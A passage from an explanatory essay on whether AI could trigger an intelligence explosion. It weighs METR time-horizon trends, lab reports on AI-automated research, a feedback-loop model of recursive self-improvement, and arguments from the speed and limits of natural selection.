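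The table combines METR's January 2026 estimates, its later results for two newer models and Epoch AI's scores.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | – |
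| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. That is 3.6-fold growth a year since 2019 and 17-fold growth a year since 2024.

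Part of this speed-up came from a change in the tasks METR used. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the earlier set and 89 days with the new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. In March 2026 METR also corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%, but a correction of that size would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

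The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of two doublings, or about six months of progress at the recent rate. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, METR can't tell whether the model's horizon is 20 hours or 200 hours.

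The time horizon grows exponentially while the index rises in roughly a straight line, but both can describe the same models. In the formula above, the odds of success are (h/t)^k, so they depend on the ratio of the horizon to the length of the task. The logarithm of that ratio is ln h − ln t, and ln h rises in a straight line when h doubles at regular intervals. The index behaves more like ln h than like h. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled 5.9 times and the index rose by 24 points, or about four points per doubling. At that rate, a rise of 15 index points a year would match a doubling of the time horizon about every 100 days.

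The index can look exponential too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines capability as e raised to the power of the index, so the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 becomes a factor of nearly nine million. That factor has no practical meaning, and the paper's conclusions don't depend on it.

A change of slope is better evidence than either shape, and both measures became steeper around 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly double the earlier pace. The new pace has been fairly steady, with a rise of 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. So far, progress seems to have sped up once, whereas an intelligence explosion would make it keep speeding up. METR's fits are consistent with this, but they cover only models released up to March 2025. For those models, an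 exponential matched the time horizons much better than a hyperbola did.

### Chips, staff and money

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, collects estimates of how quickly the inputs to AI have grown.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train notable models, since 2010 | 4 to 5 times |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3 times |
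| Staff at leading laboratories, 2023–2025 | 2 to 3 times |
| Revenue of AI companies | about 3 times |

Training methods have also improved. The most common estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, although one recent estimate that covers every stage of training is that it falls to a tenth.

These inputs could account for the whole trend in the index. Models trained with about 2.7 times as much computation tend to score about 6.5 points higher, so fourfold or fivefold growth in computation would add 9 or 10 points a year. A threefold gain in efficiency should have the same effect as tripling computation, adding another 7 points. Together, these gains slightly exceed the 15 points a year that Epoch AI observes, even without counting any research done by AI.

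This is a rough calculation. Models that use more computation are usually newer as well, so some of the 6.5 points attributed to chips may have come from better methods. The calculation also doesn't explain why the index rose more slowly before 2024, when training computation was growing at much the same rate.

One possible reason is that companies began to use much more of their computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training rewards its successes. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year and predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of the computing budget. For example, if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the budget and grows tenfold a year while the total budget grows fourfold, it takes up nearly the whole budget after five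 years and can then grow only as fast as the total. But this explanation is incomplete, because Epoch AI dates the steeper trend from early 2024, several months before the first leading models trained mainly in this way appeared.

The timing is stronger evidence against AI itself as the cause. The index began to rise faster in 2024, but Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote only a few per cent of the company's code before February 2025, about a year later. Researchers were barely using these tools when the acceleration began, so the tools can't have caused it. Researchers may still be using AI to sustain the faster pace, which might otherwise have slowed.

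Spending is also partly driven by feedback. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips to train better models. This loop could speed up progress even if AI did no research, and Kurzweil included a similar one when he added growing investment to his model. At present, though, investors fund much of the laboratories' spending, so the loop depends on what they expect AI to earn as well as on what it earns now.

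### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has the most detailed figures on AI doing AI research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. This figure counts the lines that the company's records attribute to Claude, and it may understate the share because the records have gaps and people did not write all of the remaining lines by hand. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

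In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, AI tools made experienced developers slower.

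In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that it rates work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, drawing on Slack messages and other internal records. By August, 26% of its AI research and development had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

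The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change in Claude's ability. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to AL4. The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

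Tests with a fixed goal are easier to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

The Decoder reports that METR tried something similar from a much harder starting point. People had already made 82 improvements to a program for training a small language model, which together made it 33 times as fast. By METR's very uncertain estimate, each further 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models this program and up to $10,000 each to spend, and they made only small contributions. Anthropic's program had left much more room for improvement. AI may therefore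 be very good at finding the easy gains in a piece of code but much less useful once people have found them, which is what diminishing returns would produce.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next in a research project. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, acted as judge and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The best model of November 2025 had scored 51%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts this result as evidence for acceleration. The improvement from one model to the next is more convincing than the comparison with people, which is weak because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly. At 127 moments when the researcher's choice was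 already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

In a longer trial, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

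No outsider has verified the laboratories' own figures, though Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computation that goes to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026, but this figure doesn't measure what the agents achieve. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

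Even taken at face value, the figures don't show a large acceleration. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 finds no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. This is compatible with staff feeling four times as productive, since they may still have to wait for experiments to run or colleagues to check their work. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. Todd likewise thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

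Even a real twofold speed-up would not show that progress will keep accelerating. Ramez Naam, whose Intel example Vinding used, distinguishes between a higher level of progress and a higher rate of progress. If AI tools double the output of researchers who were adding 15 points a year to the index, and the work doesn't get harder, they will add 30 points a year from then on, which is faster but constant. If the work does get harder, they will drift back towards 15 points a year, though the index will stay permanently higher than it would have been without the tools. The pace will keep rising only if each new generation of tools speeds researchers up enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

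### How strong is the feedback?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* turns this into a number. In its basic loop, more capable AI adds to research effort, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI more capable. The strength of the loop is

r × e × s

where r is the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and s is the number of index points gained when efficiency grows e-fold (here the constant 2.7). If the product is above 1, AI progress would accelerate without any more people, chips or money. This is the same condition as a feedback exponent above 1.

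Cunningham and his co-authors set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set s at 6.5, based on the relation between computation and the index. With these values, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each index point raised research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic about 15% more productive at research.

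The best available estimate is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, their productivity has risen about 9% per point. The loop's strength would then be about 0.56.

A loop below 1 can still matter a lot. At 0.56, each improvement leads to further improvements 56%, 32%, 18% and so on as large as the original, for a total of about 2.3 times the original, counting the original itself. If a company permanently raised its research effort by 10%, its algorithms would eventually be about 24% better, compared with 10% without the loop. But the total gain would be finite, and continued growth would still need more chips and people.

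The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. In the table, research effort always grows threefold a year, while the other two uncertain inputs vary.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in researchers' productivity over 16 points | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 |

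The tenfold figure is the recent estimate for all stages of training. With that figure, the reported fourfold gain in productivity would put the loop above the threshold. The 9% return per point is also an average over 16 points. If nearly all of the gain came in the last eight, the recent return would be about twice as high, enough to cross the threshold even with the threefold figure.

Other corrections lower the figure. Research depends on experiments as well as people, so making a researcher four times as productive does not quadruple research effort. If staff account for a third of research effort, which roughly matches one estimate of their pay as a share of training costs, 0.56 falls to 0.19. In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

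The loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose two programs each use half of a system's computing resources, and AI can improve only one. Making that program a hundred times as efficient cuts the system's total use by just under half, because the other program uses as much as before. The paper calls such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and describes them as very likely, since AI does best where a computer can check the answer quickly. For the same reason, AI could get much better at optimising programs without getting much better at work that is harder to check.

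The gains from more efficient algorithms may also depend on having more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that training methods improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If many of the gains appear only at large scale, a company that automated its research but had no new chips would not get the full benefit.

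### Kurzweil's date and the definition of human level

Kurzweil's prediction that AI will match people by 2029 no longer looks unusually early. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees at least a 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Three years from early 2026 is also about 2029.

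Forecasters have been more sceptical about a large acceleration. In a METR pilot study of August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective computation (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, gave 8%.

These estimates differ partly because different people made them at different times. Clark works for a company that sells AI, and the forecasters answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed. The estimates also concern different events. An AI that can train its successor might still be unable to run a school, and it might not triple the pace of progress if chips were scarce.

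The time horizon shows roughly how much the definition matters. The dates below are calculated from a 16-hour horizon in April 2026 and assume steady doubling, with 167 hours in a working month and 2,000 in a working year. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so the bottom row shows a field where they are a hundred times shorter than in software.

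| What AI can do half the time | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long software tasks | early 2027 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| Year-long software tasks | late 2027 | mid-2028 | late 2029 |
| Year-long tasks in the harder field | mid-2029 | late 2030 | mid-2033 |

In this example, changing only the task used to define human-level AI moves its date by two and a half to five and a half years, while changing only the speed of progress moves it by one to four years. The definition therefore causes more of the spread in dates than disagreement about the pace of progress does.

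Kurzweil's forecast covers everything that people can do, so his date depends on the abilities in which AI is weakest, and on a success rate above 50%. Under the table's assumptions, his date requires the fastest measured doubling time to continue for three more years, unless progress in the weaker fields speeds up. The text-only Turing test in his bet with Kapor is less demanding, since a machine could pass it without being able to cook a meal.

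### Separating feedback from spending

A faster rise in the index or the time horizon would not show that AI was causing it, because the improvement could have come from companies using more chips. The share of code that AI writes would not show this either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies also report how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than labour. Todd suggests watching the price of computation, which might rise if algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips was growing, although it would also rise if more customers wanted to use AI.

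*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a stricter test. An AI system must help build a successor that is better at making the next improvement, either by needing less work for a similar gain or by achieving more with the same resources. Each later system must improve on its predecessor in the same way. A laboratory could check this by randomly assigning older or newer models to similar research teams with the same chips and the same amount of time. If the models were ten index points apart, the threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* would require the teams with the newer model to do more than four times as much effective research as the teams with the older one.

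Such an experiment would be expensive, but a chip shortage could provide a cheaper test. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If growth in computation and staff slowed sharply for several years while the index kept rising by 15 points a year, more spending could not explain the rise. AI-driven research would then be the leading explanation, unless people had found a better training method on their own.

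## Would freedom from natural selection bring an intelligence explosion?

Current measurements can't settle whether AI will cause an intelligence explosion, so some people argue from biology. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to turn the first nervous systems into human brains. Engineers work much faster, and their machines don't have to fit inside a skull or run on the energy an animal can get from food. On this view, natural selection slowed the growth of intelligence, which should become explosive without it.

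### Evolution as a slow designer

Kurzweil made the argument from speed in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He regards intelligence as the ability to achieve goals with limited resources, including time. He gives evolution an IQ just above zero because it took billions of years to produce the human brain. People have created a great deal in a few thousand years, so he concludes that they are far more intelligent than evolution. He expects the machines they build to be more intelligent still.

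This argument is a good answer to the claim that a designer can't produce something more intelligent than itself, since natural selection has no intelligence and still produced Einstein. But the argument gives little reason to expect people to do the same soon, because evolution had billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms, and engineers have neither.

Yudkowsky estimates that natural selection needs about 875 generations, or about 22,000 years for humans, to spread a gene through a population of 500,000 if the gene gives its carriers 3% more surviving offspring. The gene has only a 6% chance of spreading at all, because most new mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare. A software company, by contrast, can put a 3% improvement into every copy of a program within days.

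Many useful genes can spread at once, but not if each is useful only when the one before it is already common. Ten genes that had to spread in sequence would take over 200,000 years. Selection also can't favour a change because it will be useful later. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient but extremely rare in living things, because few of the intermediate forms would help an animal. An engineer, though, can imagine the finished wheel and work towards it.

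Speed alone would not cause an explosion, though. A designer who worked at a constant speed, a thousand times as fast as selection, would only reach the same point a thousand times sooner. Yudkowsky's main argument is therefore about feedback. Selection improved brains, but better brains did not make selection better at improving them. An AI that could redesign itself would use each improvement to make the next one.

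How much this feedback matters depends on how intelligence responds to design work. Let W be the total design work so far, and suppose that intelligence equals W^a. Under selection, W grows at a steady rate. If the mind does its own design work, W grows in proportion to intelligence, so

dW/dt = cW^a.

This is the equation for the feedback exponent again, with a in place of p. In the table, everything starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year.

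| a | Intelligence after 20 years of steady outside work | Intelligence after 20 years if the mind does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | infinite |

Yudkowsky thinks that human evolution followed a curve with *a* equal to 1 or somewhat higher. Growth is explosive only if *a* is above 1, so his conclusion depends on a slight upward bend in the curve, and nobody has a scale of intelligence on which to measure that bend.

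He also expects that any mind improving itself without help will either get stuck or break through, with only a narrow range in between. Today's AI systems still get plenty of help from engineers, so their steady progress doesn't yet test his prediction.

### How much can selection achieve in a generation?

Several researchers have calculated the maximum speed of natural selection. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura put it at about one bit per generation, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a population doubles every generation and only half of the young survive to breed. If genes alone determine which half survives, the selection in that generation amounts to one bit.

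In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a more general limit that he first published in 1995. If the average pair has N offspring, a species can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. That is two bits with 8 offspring, one with 4 and a third of a bit with 2.5. The brain gets only part of this gain because the whole body shares it.

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly 7 million years ago, or 280,000 generations of 25 years each. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 280,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes, to the human design. This is about as much information as 6,000 words of plain English text.

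The British physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good sites. Suppose G is 10,000 and each site is equally likely to be good or bad. The average animal then has 5,000 good sites, and nearly all have between 4,900 and 5,100. If only the fitter half breed, the parents average about 5,040, a gain of 40 good sites from one round of selection.

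Sexual reproduction allows these gains to continue. Without it, each child is nearly a copy of its parent, so good sites from different families can't combine. The descendants of a few superior animals take over, and further progress must wait for new mutations. With sex, each child receives a random mixture of its parents' sites. Some children get more good sites than either parent and others get fewer, so the next generation varies almost as widely as the last, and selection can gain nearly 40 more. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), a review, likewise reports that selection can gain at most one unit per generation in asexual species, while in sexual species the maximum rises with the square root of the number of sites.

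For a genome of 100 million bits, the size Worden uses for humans, MacKay's limit is around 10,000 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could set every bit in about 250,000 years.

Worden considers the model absurd because fitness is not a sum of separate contributions. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing, so he thinks the contributions at least multiply. But multiplication alone doesn't make his limit hold. If each good site made an animal 1% fitter instead of adding a fixed amount, the animals would rank in the same order and the same half would breed. His objection is stronger when a site is useless or harmful without particular others, as often happens in complicated organs.

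His own example is a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. The organ is very unlikely to appear all at once, so he divides it into ten stages of four bits. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so all ten take about 1,300, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. That rate is plausible for one organ, but in a sexual species unrelated improvements can spread at the same time, so the species as a whole may gain information much faster.

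The figure of 35 kilobytes could therefore be far too low. It could also be too high, because the rate of one bit per generation assumes that chance plays no part in who survives. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post that accepts the one-bit limit, Yudkowsky adds that most selection only preserves what a species already has. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in a hundred million each generation, and selection has to keep removing the harmful errors.

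Researchers have not agreed on what to measure. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes a new measure and mentions a naive estimate of at least 49 megabytes for the human genome, 1,400 times 35 kilobytes. That total includes everything inherited from earlier ancestors, such as the chemistry of cells. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a critical essay, objects that MacKay assumes random mating and that his model and Worden's also leave out culture. Parents who teach their children to cook, for example, pass on something useful without changing a gene.

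Even an exact figure would not measure how hard the design was to find. A programmer could type 35 kilobytes in a few days, but only after working out what the design should be. A random ten-letter password contains only 47 bits, yet guessing it could take up to 141 trillion tries. Selection had an easier task than guessing a password because partly correct designs helped animals survive.

The estimate is more useful for comparing brains. Worden concludes that the human brain contains at most a few per cent more design information than the brains of other primates, and that most of its growth came from extra copies of existing circuits. If he is right, a small change in design together with a larger brain greatly increased what people could do. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes small changes to AI systems will bring large gains.

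### Which limits do machines escape?

A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and the rest of the body may have had to use less as a result. *Humans Evolved Weak Muscles to Feed Brain's Growth, Study Suggests* (Vergano, 2014) reports research that compared people with chimpanzees and monkeys and suggested that human muscles had weakened even faster than brains had grown. Intelligence also takes time to develop. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that clever animals may take longer to mature, and that learning is less useful to an animal that is likely to die young.

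Machines escape most of these limits, but each escape has a price.

| Limit on brains | How machines escape it | Cost that replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| The body supplies little energy | Companies can buy more electricity | Power stations, cooling and fuel |
| The head has to pass through the birth canal | A computer can fill a building | Chips, and delays between distant parts |
| A neuron needs about a millisecond to recover after firing | A processor takes billions of steps a second | Waiting for memory, data and experiments |
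| Each person spends years learning | Developers can copy a trained model | Training the original, and running the copies |
| Skills die with their owner | Files can last indefinitely | Replacing models that go out of date |

The larger a computer is, the longer signals take to cross it. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes a microsecond to cross a building 300 metres long, and a two-gigahertz processor completes 2,000 steps in that time. The building can hold far more computing power than a skull, but its parts can't all exchange signals as quickly as the parts of one chip.

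Copying has a less obvious drawback. A reader who commented on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* thought that identical copies would duplicate one another's work and share blind spots, so that a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics. Developers could reduce the problem by training different models, but would lose some of the savings from copying.

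Escaping a limit also helps only if that limit was holding intelligence back. Yudkowsky doubts that the birth canal limited intelligence in recent evolution, since some people have larger heads than average without having harmed their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He expects evolution to balance the uses of energy, so that brains stop growing once a little more energy for the brain adds no more surviving offspring than the same energy for the immune system.

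This suggests that brain size was limited more by the value of thinking to an animal than by the width of the pelvis. A company has no such limit and can add computing power for as long as the results are worth more than they cost, so machines can become much larger than brains.

### Brain size and the returns to intelligence

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky argues from this growth that the returns to intelligence did not fall sharply while humans evolved. A mutation might allow a brain to do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain would then shrink, saving the energy. Instead, the brains of human ancestors grew larger as they became better organised. Better organisation must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend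 more on lighting.

The growth was also modest. A fourfold increase is only two doublings, so the step from an ape's abilities to a human's did not require exponentially more computing power. This reasonably answers critics who think every gain in intelligence requires such an increase, although he can't say how much of the step came from brain size and how much from organisation.

His other evidence is timing. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the later interval should have been much longer. He accepts that these species don't mark equal steps in intelligence, and that selection for intelligence probably became stronger as people depended more on their brains. Stronger selection could have hidden falling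 returns.

Yudkowsky replies that returns could not have fallen very far. A mutation that helps only slightly will probably disappear, so if each improvement had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, brains would have stopped evolving. But he allows that if people strongly preferred the cleverest mates, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought many more children, and the pace of evolution would then make the returns to intelligence look larger than they were.

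The argument makes sharply falling returns unlikely, but brain sizes and stone tools are much too rough a record to show whether a was 0.9 or 1.1.

He also points out that only one highly intelligent species exists. If returns were falling, he argues, other species should have nearly caught up, much as many species have similarly strong poisons. This is weaker evidence, because our ancestors did have close rivals, Neanderthals and other humans, who died out only a few tens of thousands of years ago.

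### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

In *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay that he and Yudkowsky debated in 2021, Paul Christiano argued against an inference from human evolution to AI. The inference is that if a fairly small change turned an ape into an animal that could reach the Moon, a small change to an AI system might produce a similar leap. Christiano's argument was that chimpanzees have to find food and deal with rivals, and skill at science or technology would do little for most of them. Selection had therefore hardly favoured such skills before human ancestors began to benefit from them. Some simple changes that would greatly improve these skills were probably still available, so progress was fast once selection began to favour it.

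Suppose a car maker spends fifty years improving only comfort and then starts to work on speed. Its cars will suddenly get much faster, because nobody has yet made the easy improvements. We shouldn't expect the same jump from a company that had worked on speed from the start. AI developers are like the second company, since they have always wanted their systems to be useful. Christiano therefore expects them to find the simple changes early and make fairly continuous progress rather than a sudden leap, though that progress could still become very fast.

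In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo tests this argument by dividing human intelligence into general skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language and teaching. Chimpanzees are good at the general and social skills but very poor at the cultural ones. No animal except humans has even a simple form of language, though parrots can pronounce words perfectly well. If better communication would have helped many species and none of them developed it, the changes it required may have been harder to find than Christiano supposes.

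A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* replied that simple changes must have existed, because humans evolved. The commenter thinks the disagreement is about whether AI developers would overlook similar changes. Developers might overlook a valuable ability if it improved none of the results they were measuring. But unlike natural selection, they can look for abilities that bring no immediate benefit.

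Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives another reason why the human case may be special. Most of what an animal learned during its life was lost when it died. Once people could pass knowledge on, each generation could start from what the last had learned. Developers already train language models on a large part of what people have written, so AI systems have much less to gain from discovering culture.

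If culture explains most of the human advantage, that advantage may have been a one-time gain, because first being able to share knowledge may have mattered much more than any later improvement in sharing it. Yudkowsky considers this possibility but suggests that people may have barely crossed the threshold of sharing knowledge. Speech is a slow way to share skills, while machines could copy them perfectly. He offers the printing press as evidence that later improvements can matter a lot.

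It may be impossible to work out what started human culture by studying people alive today. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* notes that genes and culture shaped each other for about ten thousand generations. Human children learn unusually well from adults, for example, but this ability could be a result of living with culture rather than its cause.

Christiano's objection is a good answer to the simple prediction that AI will leap as human ability did. It doesn't prove that progress will be smooth, since developers may still miss something important. So far, the fairly steady rise in AI test scores since 2024 fits his view better than it fits a sudden leap.

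### The bias in our own existence

Arguments from evolution are also subject to a selection effect. People often reason that if unguided evolution produced human intelligence, it can't be extremely difficult for engineers to do the same. Shulman and Bostrom reply that anyone who can consider the argument must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so every evolved civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, even if that happens on only one planet in 10^1000.

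Our conclusion depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is disputed. Suppose it is equally likely that intelligence evolves on one planet in a million or on one in a billion. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour possibilities in proportion to how many observers they contain. The first possibility contains a thousand times as many, so it becomes a thousand times as likely. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. If the universe is large enough for both possibilities to produce observers, our existence then leaves the odds equal.

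The timing of evolutionary events can reduce the uncertainty. Yudkowsky gives the example of people who have five hours to open five locks, each of which would normally take much longer. Most fail, but the few who succeed tend to spend about as long on each lock, whether it normally takes ten hours or a hundred. By analogy, very unlikely steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short for such a step. The origin of life or of complex cells could easily have been one, but engineers don't have to repeat either.

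Intelligence also evolved separately in octopuses and crows, whose last common ancestor was a simple, worm-like animal. The steps from that ancestor to their level of intelligence therefore probably did not require extraordinary luck, unless the ancestor already had an exceptionally promising nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. The evidence should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is possible.

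They also calculate the computing power needed to repeat evolution on a computer. They estimate that about 10^25 neurons exist in animals at any time. Simulating that many for a billion years, and finishing within one year, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, though their inputs seem to put the lower end nearer 10^34. A million of Nvidia's H100 chips perform about 10^21 operations a second, so even 10^31 is ten billion times more than they can manage.

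Engineers would not have to copy all of evolution's waste. Much selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and animals kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom think a better search might be five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude more efficient, but they have no good way to tell which. To be faster than selection, design therefore has to find good solutions in far fewer trials, not just run on fast computers.

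### Doubts about design, and a proposed ceiling

Some critics think people exaggerate design's advantage over natural selection. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a contributor to the reasoning and AI discussion site LessWrong accepts that intelligent designers can plan ahead and cross gaps that selection can't, but argues that designers and selection both depend on luck to find anything truly new. The critic adds that evolution even produced altruism, which benefits a group beyond the individual, and that human designers have shown no comparable ingenuity. The critic concludes that intelligence is not many levels above evolution.

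The post also compares aircraft with birds and insects. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight and catch prey on a mountainside, while artificial flight still can't match natural flight for energy efficiency or manoeuvrability. As a commenter pointed out, comparing lifting power is unfair because small things are stronger for their size. Aircraft fly much faster and carry far more than any bird. Engineers surpassed evolution at the tasks they cared about without matching it at everything, and AI researchers could do the same.

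Altruism is a weak example too. Biologists can easily explain much of it, because an animal that helps its relatives also helps copies of its own genes. The critic's point about luck is better. If new ideas lie further and further apart, greater intelligence has to extend the search faster than the distances grow, which is a form of the problem of diminishing returns to research. But the critic also asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and programs have since done so, which means that in one field machines have found new ideas without depending on human luck.

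In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, the writer James Miles argues that intelligence has a ceiling. Intelligence normally stays low, he says, because cleverer animals are better at cheating, which makes large groups unstable. Language and shared ideas let humans escape this constraint and live in groups of thousands. But once culture held groups together, he argues, selection no longer had anything to act on, so people stopped getting smarter. He thinks intelligent beings elsewhere would have stopped at about the same level.

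The second half of this argument is doubtful. Culture changes which genes help people have children, but some genes still help more than others. For example, some populations evolved the ability to digest milk in adulthood after people began to keep cattle. Even if Miles is right about living things, his ceiling applies only to intelligence that evolves naturally, so it would not stop engineers from building something smarter.

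Miles's argument is still useful here because it reverses the usual picture. Kurzweil emphasises how slowly selection improved brains, but Miles's point is that selection was what improved them. If it stopped, brains would stop improving rather than improve faster.

### A brake and an engine

Natural selection drove the growth of intelligence and also kept it slow, so both descriptions can be true. Without selection, machines need another source of improvement. A program that nobody works on will stay the same, even if it has no biological limits. At present, engineers and the companies that pay them supply the effort, with growing help from AI.

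In the equation dA/dt = cA^p, faster design means a larger c. Freedom from the limits of skull size and food supply raises the ceiling on growth. Neither changes p, which determines whether growth explodes. If p is 0.5 and c is a hundred times as large as in the earlier example, then after 20 years a technology that starts at 1 reaches about 10,000 instead of 4. That would transform the world, but the technology's growth rate would have fallen from 1,000% a year to about 10%.

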